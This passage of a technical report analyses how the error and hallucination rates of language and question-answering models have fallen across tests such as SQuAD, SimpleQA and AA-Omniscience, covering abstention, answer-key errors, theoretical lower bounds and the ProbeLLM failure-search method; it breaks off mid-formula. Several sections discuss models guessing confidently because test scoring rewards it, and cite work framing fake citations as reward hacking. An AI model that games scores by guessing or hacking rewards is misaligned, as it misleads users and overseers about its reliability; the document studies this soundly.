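Test designers also decide how hard a new test is at the start. SimpleQA's designers originally chose questions to be difficult for GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes a corrected version of the test. The first leader on SQuAD got 39.5% of the answers wrong in August 2016, while GPT-4o gave wrong answers or none to more than 60% of the SimpleQA questions in 2024. A curve through the two results would show the field getting worse, so an analyst has to fit each test separately.

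### Reading comprehension from 2016 to 2021

SQuAD has the best-documented record of the older tests. Stanford keeps the test answers secret, runs each submitted system itself and publishes dated results. The strictest score counts an answer as wrong unless it exactly matches one of the reference answers. The lowest error rate achieved on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 28.4% at the end of 2016 to 24.6% in mid-2017, 17.9% at the end of 2017, 16.0% in mid-2018 and 12.6% at the end of 2018.

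The next table shows the candidate curves fitted to those five values, with the later records held out. As before, the typical miss is expressed roughly as a percentage of the error rate.

| Method | Typical miss, 2016–2018 | End of 2019 | End of 2020 | End of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.7% | 3.8% | Below zero | Below zero |
| Exponential | 4.0% | 8.4% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Exponential plus 1% floor | 4.0% | 8.5% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
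| Power law starting in January 2016 | 6.2% | 10.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| No change after 2018 | – | 12.6% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Actual record | – | 10.1% | 9.8% | 9.4% |

Although the power law fits the first five records worst, it predicts the later ones best. Its forecast for the end of 2021 is 15% too low, while the exponential's is 61% too low. Starting the power law in the middle of 2016 changes that forecast to 9.3%, so the choice of start date matters little here.

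The early records didn't show where the error would level off. The best-fitting floor for the exponential is 1%, which hardly improves the fit, and the best floor for the power law is zero. But the record error rate was 10.1% in May 2019 and barely fell after that.

The answer key may explain part of that plateau. Human answers did not exactly match the key 17.7% of the time, often because two people mark different stretches of text, such as "July 1969" and "1969". People scored 91.2% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The date when machines matched people therefore depends on the score, since they passed the human exact-match score in January 2018 and the human F1 in September. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues had originally put human F1 at 86.8% in *SQuAD*, a score machines passed in November 2017.

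Researchers were also moving to SQuAD 2.0, which adds more than 50,000 questions with no answer in the passage. BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo had an error rate of 21.4% on the first version, and Stanford's modified copy of it had an error rate of 36.6% on the second. The lowest error rate on SQuAD 2.0 then fell to 9.1% by June 2021, and nobody has beaten it on the leaderboard since. Large language models had by then become the main subject of research, so the lack of new records does not show that the technology stopped improving.

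The models' low error rates on SQuAD did not fully carry over to other texts. When researchers wrote similar questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, people's F1 scores fell by at most 3 points, while the models' scores fell considerably more on two of the new sets.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

SQuAD 2.0 rewards a model for abstaining only when the passage has no answer. On a test of general knowledge, a model can abstain whenever it is unsure, so an analyst needs the shares of questions that the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines to answer.

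OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Accuracy fell slightly, and wrong answers fell by almost two thirds only because the newer model declined to answer far more often.

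Even the phrase "hallucination rate" has several meanings, and they give very different accounts of this pair.

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Questions the model answered | 76% | 54% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 99% | 33% |

An exponential through the first row would reach 0.1% in May 2027, 21 months after GPT-5-thinking-mini came out. But these figures give no reason to think the model would know more by then. It could reach 0.1% by declining nearly every question it now gets wrong, while still answering only 22% correctly.

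The same thing happened with larger models on AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test's net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025), so the percentage of wrong answers is the percentage of right answers minus the net score.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 56% of questions correctly and had a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. This means it got about 43% wrong, although the two scores come from different dates. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% correctly with a net score of 33, according to Artificial Analysis, so it got 22% wrong. The rate of wrong answers roughly halved between two models with almost the same accuracy.

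A record for the fewest wrong answers would be meaningless, since a model that never answers makes no mistakes. The last row of the table above gives Artificial Analysis' definition of the hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current version of the test, at 8%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

Instructions also affect how often a model declines to answer. When Epoch AI asked models the SimpleQA Verified questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes. The average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it retested. Epoch AI then retired its old scores because they had partly measured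 willingness to guess.

### The reversal of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI (2025) reported in the models' system card that both hallucinated more than their predecessor, o1, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, wrong |
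|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It attributed the difference between o1 and o3 to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. On PersonQA, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers per hundred questions than o1. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause.

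The wrong-answer rate can be separated into two parts:

w = (1 − k) × g

Let k be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and g its guess rate, the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. On PersonQA, 1 − k fell by nearly a quarter, from 53% for o1 to 41% for o3. But g rose from 30% to 80%, so o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, even though it also gave more correct ones.

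In OpenAI's earlier, first SimpleQA tests, the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested in *Introducing SimpleQA* that they might use their reasoning to recognise when they did not know the answer. The reversal shows that reasoning alone does not guarantee that a model will decline when it does not know.

Later models partly reversed the increase. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* reports that GPT-5-thinking, without web search, answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% wrongly. It lists o3 at 54% right and 46% wrong, whereas the system card gave 49% and 51%. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the standard error of each figure is under 0.8 percentage points, and the five-point gap between the o3 figures is more likely due to a different version of the model or a change in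 the test set-up than to chance. Wrong answers fell by 13% or 22% from o3 to GPT-5-thinking, depending on which o3 figure is right.

The smaller reversal in the GPT-5 series also appears in the share of responses with at least one major error. Aigazine reports that this share rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell with GPT-5.2.

Most reliability growth models can't represent such a history. The Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves only fall, and an S-shaped curve can rise only before its decline. Crow's model can represent a system getting worse, but only if it does so throughout the record. If the PersonQA increase continued at the same percentage rate, the share of wrong answers would exceed 100% by about October 2025.

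Models of imperfect debugging would attribute the increase in errors to new faults introduced by fixes, but o3 also gave more right answers than o1. A forecaster would do better to fit a growth curve to 1 − k, which depends on what models know, and to treat the guess rate as something developers can change between versions.

### Fitting a current test

AA-Omniscience has enough results for a rough test of that approach. The next table lists models that set records for the share of questions answered correctly, with their release dates. The figure for Grok 4 comes from The Decoder's report that Gemini 3 Pro beat it by 14 points. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card for that model.

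| Model | Release | Questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (held out) | November 2026 | 21% |

An exponential fitted to the first three error rates falls by 60% a year and forecasts a rate of 17% for November 2026. A power law that starts in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, forecasts 19%, and a straight line forecasts 7%. If the rate did not change after April, it would be 29%. The best-fitting error floor for the exponential is zero because the decline was speeding up.

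The exponential and the power law both come close to the actual 21%, but this result can't show which is better. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. If it removed a tenth of the questions, and Fable 5.2 would have answered them all correctly, the model's error rate on the old test would be 19%, as the power law forecasts. If it removed a fifth, the rate would be 17%, as the exponential forecasts. As with Switchboard, the start date also matters. A power law that starts in July 2024 forecasts exactly the published 21%.

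Wrong answers are much harder to forecast. Gemini 3 Pro got about 43% of the questions wrong in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 22% wrong three months later. An exponential through those two points gives 3% for November 2026. Fable 5.2's net score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong, four times the forecast. In between, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got about 37% wrong despite answering 57% correctly. The forecast failed because it extrapolated from a fall in the guess rate that was not the start of a trend.

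Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the test, but not the fewest wrong answers. When it doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer about 57% of the time, compared with 4% for a version of Gemini 4. That Gemini model must therefore get fewer than 4% of all the questions wrong.

Memorised answers probably do not explain these gains. Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models tested in October 2026, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, and the public questions were if anything slightly harder.

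### Nielsen's forecast of zero hallucinations

In early 2025, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen made a forecast in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline* by fitting a straight line to the hallucination rates and release dates of 72 models from a public leaderboard. The line falls by 3 percentage points a year and reaches zero in February 2027.

The leaderboard uses HHEM, a program that checks whether a model's summary agrees with the document it summarises. This check does not test what a model knows, so a model can have a low error rate on the leaderboard and still give many wrong answers on SimpleQA.

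The slope and end date imply an average rate of about 6% in February 2025 and about 0.6% in December 2026. The line would go below zero in February 2027. If an exponential curve passed through the same values for the end of 2022 and February 2025, the rate would still be about 3% in February 2027 and would not reach 0.1% until 2037. As with editing time in translation, the end date depends on a straight line, which cannot continue because the rate cannot be negative.

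Results on other tests are mixed. The line gives 3.5% for December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. In OpenAI's tests, 0.8% of that model's claims were wrong, well below the line, but 5.8% of its responses had a major error, well above it. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of questions wrong. These results don't test the HHEM forecast directly, but they rule out interpreting it to mean that AI models will stop giving false answers by early 2027.

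Nielsen's line also averages small and large models, so it is a poor guide to the best system's error rate at a given date. One version of OpenAI's o3-mini had a rate of 0.8% when the line was near 6%. Nielsen made a second forecast from model size, in which the hallucination rate falls by 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and reaches zero at about 10 trillion parameters, also around 2027. The agreement between the two forecasts is weak support for that date, because both use the same leaderboard and newer models tend to be larger.

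Nielsen wrote that a regression line is not a true predictor of the future, and expected a few hard-to-fix errors to remain after 2027, though hallucination would be an insignificant problem in most fields.

### A test that looks for failures

All the tests so far use a fixed list of questions. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, used a language model to write new ones, with web search and a programming tool to work out the correct answers. Their program, ProbeLLM, starts from questions in existing tests, then alternates between exploring new topics and writing variations on earlier questions. It favours lines of questioning that have already produced many failures, but also gives a bonus to those it has explored little.

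| OpenAI model | Release | Average error rate | Failure clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |

A cluster is a group of failures with similar questions and mistakes. An exponential fitted to the first three error rates forecasts 33% for GPT-5.2, close to the actual 29%. But ProbeLLM chooses its questions to make each model fail, so these rates are not failure intensities in ordinary use.

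Suppose two models each fail on half the questions in one weak topic and on none elsewhere. If the first model's weak topic makes up 10% of ordinary questions and the second's makes up 1%, their error rates on ordinary questions are 5% and 0.5%. A search that finds both weak topics could report the same error rate for each model and miss the tenfold improvement. The real decline in error rates from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 may therefore be larger than the decline in ProbeLLM's figures.

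The figures also depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 32% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Both runs had 10 clusters, twice as many as in the table.

The number of clusters fell partly because the models made fewer errors. ProbeLLM tested each model on about 400 questions, so GPT-3.5 failed about 300 times and GPT-5.2 about 116 times. That is 19 failures per cluster for the older model and 23 for the newer one. Across 12 models, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between error rate and number of clusters. This link did not hold over time for models from the French developer Mistral. Their error rate fell from 81% to 57% between September 2023 and December 2025, but the number of clusters was 16 on both dates.

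The average also mixes factual questions with reading tasks and Python programming. The error rate of OpenAI's models fell from 76% to 27% when ProbeLLM started from MMLU, a broad academic exam, but only from 67% to 41% when it started from TruthfulQA. The failures that remained in GPT-5.2 included a cluster on a narrow topic in spectroscopy, which fits the pattern of repair leaving rare faults behind.

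Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the failures they found by retraining two models on a mixture of failed and correct answers. They then tested the models on questions that the original models mostly got wrong. Accuracy improved with up to 150–200 training examples, after which the gains shrank. Scores on ordinary test questions stayed stable, so the retraining did not noticeably break other answers. Repeating this cycle of testing and retraining would have produced a reliability growth record, but they did not do so.

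### Errors in the answer key

Question sets contain reference errors, as the Switchboard transcripts did. For each SimpleQA question, two people had to give the same answer independently. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the key on 94.4% of them. After reviewing the mismatches, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the whole set was faulty.

Those faults hardly affect GPT-5-thinking's 40% error rate, but they would account for more than half of a 5% error rate. Automatically generated questions have the same problem. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers correct, so several percentage points of GPT-5.2's 29% error rate could come from wrong reference answers.

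SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of the test, has 1,000 of the original questions. Google corrected answers, removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics. It also removed some questions that were too easy for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Correcting answers lowers the measured error rate, while removing easy questions raises it.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, including 3 with a faulty answer key. Without those three, its error rate is 47 out of 97, or 48.5%. If the revised test also drops 20 easy questions that the model answered correctly, its error rate rises to 61%. An analyst who joined the old and new scores into one series would report a sudden decline in accuracy. To measure the effect of the corrections alone, an analyst would need to rescore each model's old answers, as Faria and colleagues did for Switchboard.

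The corrected version can still leak into training data. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from Alibaba.

### With and without web search

The SimpleQA results above come from models without web access. Without it, GPT-5-thinking had the highest accuracy in Wizwand's table, at 55%. But in September 2025 OpenAI wrote that some models achieve nearly 100% on SimpleQA. Web search is the most likely reason for the difference, because the question writers found the answers by browsing the web.

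Switching on search is therefore a design change, and its effect can be larger than that of several generations of training. A curve fitted to results without search would not have predicted this effect, and a series that mixes results with and without search would show a sudden drop in error that no growth model could explain. Search also changes which faults remain, since errors caused by facts missing from the model can be replaced by errors caused by searching for the wrong thing or relying on a bad page.

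Knowledge still matters when search is available. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer's question about "MCP", which in context means Model Context Protocol. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on irrelevant pages.

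## Does error level off, and what sets the level?

Record-low error rates have stopped falling before. On Switchboard, the record stayed near 15% in the mid-2000s and then fell by more than two thirds. On SQuAD 1.1, it barely moved from 10% between 2019 and 2021. A handful of published results usually can't show whether such a plateau is an error floor or a pause.

### Estimating a floor from three results

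If an error rate declines exponentially towards a floor c, the part above the floor shrinks by the same factor in each interval. For three equally spaced results e₁, e₂ and e₃, this means that (e₁ − c)(e₃ − c) = (e₂ − c)². Solving for c gives

c = (e₁e₃ − e₂²) / (e₁ + e₃ − 2e₂)

The first two results could be IBM's 8.0% and 6.6% on Switchboard. Microsoft and IBM published three later records within about a year, and any of them could be the third.

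| Third result | Fall from 6.6% | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% (Microsoft, 2016) | 0.8 points | 4.7% |
| 5.5% (IBM, March 2017) | 1.1 points | 1.5% |
| 5.1% (Microsoft, August 2017) | 1.5 points | None |

With the 5.1% figure, the data show no floor, because the decline was speeding up. The error rate fell by 1.4 points and then by 1.5.

Chance alone could move the estimate almost as far. The test has about 21,400 words, so the 5.8% has a standard error of about 0.16 points even if errors are independent. Raising the 5.8% by two standard errors gives a floor of 5.9%, and lowering it by the same amount gives a floor of 1.0%.

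Treating the results as equally spaced is also a simplification. IBM published the 8.0% in May 2015 and the 6.6% in April 2016. The floor is about 4.4% if the 5.8% is dated to February 2017, when Microsoft's revised paper gave that figure, but there is no floor if it is dated to October 2016, when Microsoft announced the system. IBM's 2021 system scored 4.3%, or 2.3% after other researchers corrected the transcripts and scoring rules.

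More results help to estimate the level mainly after the curve has begun to flatten, as Lourie and colleagues found for the irreducible loss of language models. Before then, an analyst can learn more by examining the remaining errors.

### Five causes of remaining error

The cause of a plateau determines what would lower it. The table compares three remedies. Retrieval means a system looks up documents before it answers, for example by searching the web.

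| Cause | More training data | Better scoring | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference errors | No effect | Removes them by correcting the answer key | No effect |
| Ambiguous inputs | Little effect | Can reward asking what the user meant | Helps if documents settle the meaning |
| Missing or changed information | Helps until the information changes again | Can reward abstention | Helps if someone has published the answer |
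| Rare facts | Helps slowly | Can reward abstention | Helps if the search finds the right page |
| Incentives to guess | No effect | Removes them by penalising wrong answers | No effect when the search fails |

Automatic graders, like answer keys, can be wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested three of them on 240 replies from small open models. Two language models agreed with the checked labels on 97.1% and 95.4% of the replies, and a simpler text-matching program agreed on 83.8%. Even the best grader misjudged about 3% of the replies, which is too many to confirm an error rate of 0.1% for any model.

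Ambiguity is different because the answer key may be correct even though the question is incomplete. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the user meant landlines, so a larger model couldn't determine this from the prompt either.

Some information is missing, such as a birthday someone has never made public, and some goes out of date. Suppose 1% of the answers on some subject change every month, and a model's knowledge of it is six months old. About 6% of its answers will be wrong, however well it learned the old ones. Halving the delay to three months halves the error rate, so for outdated information the level depends on how often developers update the model or whether it can search.

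OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions are unanswerable. If 5% of a test's questions are unanswerable, a model will fail to answer at least 5% of the test correctly. Its share of wrong answers can still reach zero if it declines every question it can't answer correctly. In the formula from the previous section, w = (1 − k) × g, this means that 1 − k can't fall below 0.05, but developers can still reduce w by lowering the guess rate g.

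### Facts that appear only once

Rare facts are the only cause of error with a theorem about how much error they produce. The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the fact that *The Shining* came out in 1977 as an example. A model has to read that fact somewhere, but it can work out that 17 is less than 252 from the rules of arithmetic.

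In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied a model that had been pretrained to predict text but not trained further. They assumed that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it gives to groups of statements match how often such statements occur in real text.

Suppose a model's training data contain ten statements about birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give the birthday of a different person. The share of statements about people who appear only once, here 30%, is the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next birthday statement will be about somebody new. About 30% of a calibrated model's birthday statements will therefore be about people whose birthdays are not in its training data. The model has to guess these dates, and because only one of 365 is right for each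 person, nearly all of these statements will be false.

The estimate follows from the same arithmetic as the machine with 112 faults in the first section. Suppose a fact makes up a share p of all statements of its kind. The probability that it is absent from n training statements is about e^(−np), so unseen facts make up an expected share of future statements equal to

Σ p·e^(−np)

The probability that a fact appears exactly once is about np·e^(−np). Summing this over all facts and dividing by n gives the expected share of statements that appear only once, which is the same sum, Σ p·e^(−np). If p is instead a fault's failure rate and n is hours of running, this sum is the machine's failure intensity, with reading a fact corresponding to repairing a fault.

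Kalai and Vempala turned this into a lower limit:

hallucination rate ≥ M − m − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

M is the share of training statements whose fact appears nowhere else, and m measures how far the model is from calibrated. r is the ratio of true to false statements of that kind, and δ is the largest probability that the limit fails.

One example is a million posts about what people had for lunch, where half describe lunches that no other post mentions and false descriptions outnumber true ones by a million to one. For a calibrated model and a δ of 1%, the limit is 50 − 0.03 − 0.6, so at least 49% of the lunches it describes are invented. If m is 30 percentage points, the limit falls to 19%. For birthdays, r is 1/364 and the term that was 0.03 for lunches is 82 points, so this version of the theorem guarantees nothing at that level of confidence.

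Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that memorises its training data and invents statements at rate M. Its hallucination rate is therefore at most M, so no proof could raise the limit much without further assumptions.

Kalai and Vempala do not claim that hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title. The limit applies only to calibrated models, and developers usually train models further after pretraining, which reduces both hallucination and calibration. The limit also implies little about references to books and articles, because most of these appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

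The theorem also makes the idealised assumptions that the world never changes, the training data contain no mistakes, and each document states at most one fact. Kalai and Vempala admit that real documents, which state many facts, might allow hallucination rates below the theorem's lower bound.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination varies with M, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They used very simple models that predict each item from the one before, and trained each on 10,000 statements about films. As M rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The lower limit on hallucination allows a rate below M because these models also became less calibrated as M rose.

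Deliberately making models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, even though the share of one-off facts had not changed. The relationship between that share and the hallucination rate also varied between types of model and data. A forecaster therefore could not predict the error rate of a company's next product just by counting the one-off facts in its training data.

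### Scoring that rewards a guess

If further training can reduce hallucination, something else must explain why so much remains. Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues looked for that cause in a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech.

The first half of the paper extends the theorem by using a model to sort a pile of birthday statements, half of them true and half with random wrong dates. The sorter accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. The paper proves that a calibrated model's own error rate is at least about twice the sorter's. If birthdays that the model has never seen make up 20% of the true statements, the sorter rejects those. It then misclassifies about 10% of the pile, so the model's error rate is at least about 20%. This version of the bound works for birthdays, and the full formula gives a hallucination rate of at least 18%, with 99% confidence,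 for 100 million training examples with a fifth of them appearing only once.

The same argument covers errors that come from a model's design. An old-fashioned model that chooses each word by looking only at the previous two can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He". If both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. More training text can't lower this minimum error rate, but a model that looks further back removes it. This is an exact example of what Bastani and Chen called an intrinsic fault. In a recent case involving counting letters, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly found two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts one.

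The second half of the paper attributes the hallucinations that remain after later training to scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Of the ten prominent tests the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, so they end up favoring models that guess.

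The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose probability of being right is p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores retrieval products in this way with a penalty of 4 points, so that answering pays only above 80%.

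The paper also argues that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that used stored answers for a fixed list of questions, a calculator for arithmetic, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for most questions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show more clearly what is lost in practice when models abstain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they asked four leading models of 2025 the SimpleQA questions, then added a check in which each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The share of wrong answers is the published score without a penalty minus the score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

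| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Wrong answers fell by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude, though the models gained no new knowledge. Each model also lost 3 to 13 points of accuracy, which would lower its score on an ordinary leaderboard. The check can't catch a mistake that a model makes twice, and 9% to 20% of the answers were still wrong.

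The researchers also told the models the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

### Can models tell when to abstain?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better scoring cannot eliminate hallucination, because a language model has no way to detect when it lacks grounds for an answer. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase that a model learns to produce in certain contexts.

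Experiments contradict the strong form of this claim. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with a reward that scored an admission of uncertainty as highly as a right answer. Before training, the model rarely abstained on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, and got 22.3% of its answers right. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions and got 40.2% of the rest right. If it had abstained at random, its accuracy on the rest would have stayed near 22%, so it evidently had some usable signal of its own uncertainty. It still gave wrong answers to about 27% of all the questions.

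Moon's results are a more serious problem for the remedy. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using stated thresholds. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. The wording affected the models' replies far more than the stakes did. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right, the threshold barely affected their replies.

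Moon also had a separate program apply the threshold, using the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. At a threshold of 75%, a program that had learned from TriviaQA questions how to interpret those estimates scored worse on PopQA than the simple "I abstain" line did. A setting that suits one mix of questions may therefore fail on another. The larger models in the 2026 experiment did abstain more at higher thresholds, so Moon's findings may not extend to them.

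Nobody has yet measured how much of the remaining error comes from guessing and how much from missing knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names both causes but doesn't separate them empirically. Without that measurement, a forecaster can't say how much the error rate would fall if only the scoring improved.

### Why a curve with no floor can look flat

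Abstaining doesn't give a model new knowledge, so the share of questions it can't answer still depends on how quickly it learns rare facts. People write about some facts millions of times more often than others, which slows learning in the same way that rare faults slow the repair of a machine.

Suppose the i-th most common fact makes up a share of statements proportional to i^(−a), with a above 1. After n training statements, a model has probably read every fact whose share is well above 1/n, which means those up to a rank of about n^(1/a). The facts beyond rank R make up a share proportional to R^(1−a). Replacing R with n^(1/a) gives an unseen share proportional to

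n^(−(1 − 1/a))

This is a power law with a growth exponent of 1 − 1/a and no floor. The exponent is 0.5 if a is 2, and 0.2 if a is 1.25. The probability of having missed any particular fact falls exponentially, but the sum over facts of very unequal frequency falls much more slowly. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) cites a related proof by Schaeffer and colleagues that average scores can follow a power law only if unusually many problems have a success rate close to zero.

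The next table uses an exponent of 0.2. It assumes that developers add the same amount of text every year, that a model learns a fact the first time the fact appears in the text, and that the model gets 10% of questions wrong after the first year. The last column shows an exponential with a floor, fitted to years 4, 8 and 12 with the three-point formula.

| Year | True error rate | Fitted curve with a floor |
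|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 12 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 40 | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The formula gives a floor of 5.5%, although the true rate has no floor. Between years 12 and 15 the true rate falls by 0.3 points, less than half the standard error of a test with 1,000 questions, so an analyst would reasonably report a plateau. Even in year 20 the fitted and true rates differ by less than 0.2 points. The absence of a floor is of little practical help, however, because the true rate does not reach 1% until year 100,000.

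The plateau also depends on text being supplied at a steady rate. If the data doubled every year, as in the earlier speech recognition example, the same power law would have error falling by a constant 13% a year.

Kalai and Vempala remark that in collections with such unequal frequencies, a constant fraction of the items often appears exactly once, however large the collection becomes. That fraction is a share of the distinct facts, whereas their limit uses a share of all the statements, so a constant fraction does not make the limit a permanent floor. If a is 2, about half of the distinct facts in the data always appear exactly once, but their share of the statements halves each time the amount of data quadruples, and the limit falls with it.

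Error would have a permanent floor if some facts were never written down, or if new facts appeared as fast as models learned the old ones. Rarity alone would not produce one. If the number of facts is finite and fixed, Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound applies, and the unseen share must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/n. Real models learn more slowly than this calculation assumes, because recall also depends on a model's size, as Smith and colleagues found.

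### Failure types in open and fixed domains

Training fills gaps in a model's knowledge one fact at a time, while a tool such as a calculator can remove a whole type of error at once. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore count types of error instead of individual errors. They argue that the number of types is unlimited in open-ended use but limited within a fixed domain.

A fixed domain in their sense is narrower than a subject, because the kinds of request, the users, the documents the system can search, and the rules for accepting an answer must all stay the same over a given period. For example, reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction and reviewing contracts from several are different domains.

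| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If new failure types keep appearing that no finite list of earlier fixes covers, no finite list can cover them all | Proved |
| Open-ended use keeps producing such types | Assumed |
| The number of types discovered grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures seen | Assumed, based on three collections of errors |
| A fixed domain has a limited number of types | Assumed |
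| A modest number of fixes is then enough | Derived from these assumptions and an approximate formula |

The proved claim does not imply a floor in the average error rate, because it concerns the worst type of failure and ignores how often each type occurs. Suppose one type causes half of all failures, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on forever. No finite list of fixes covers every type, yet fixing the ten most common types removes 99.9% of the failures. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that an endless tail of uncovered types may contribute very little total error.

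A better-known proof by Xu and colleagues also leaves open how often users would supply the inputs on which a model fails. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), the proof establishes that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs.

Arbuzov and colleagues rely on published lists of error types to support their assumption about fixed domains. One study sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In another, two types of error accounted for 86% of failures on a programming test. Each study gives a single point, and nobody has published a curve showing how the number of types grows as failures accumulate. If the number of types grows as fast as their logarithmic formula allows, going from 17 types to 22 takes about 15 times as many failures. If it grows with the square root of the number of failures, a rate within the range they cite for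 vocabulary growth in text, the same increase takes only 1.7 times as many.

Their formula for the number of fixes is

m = C^(1 − ε/e)

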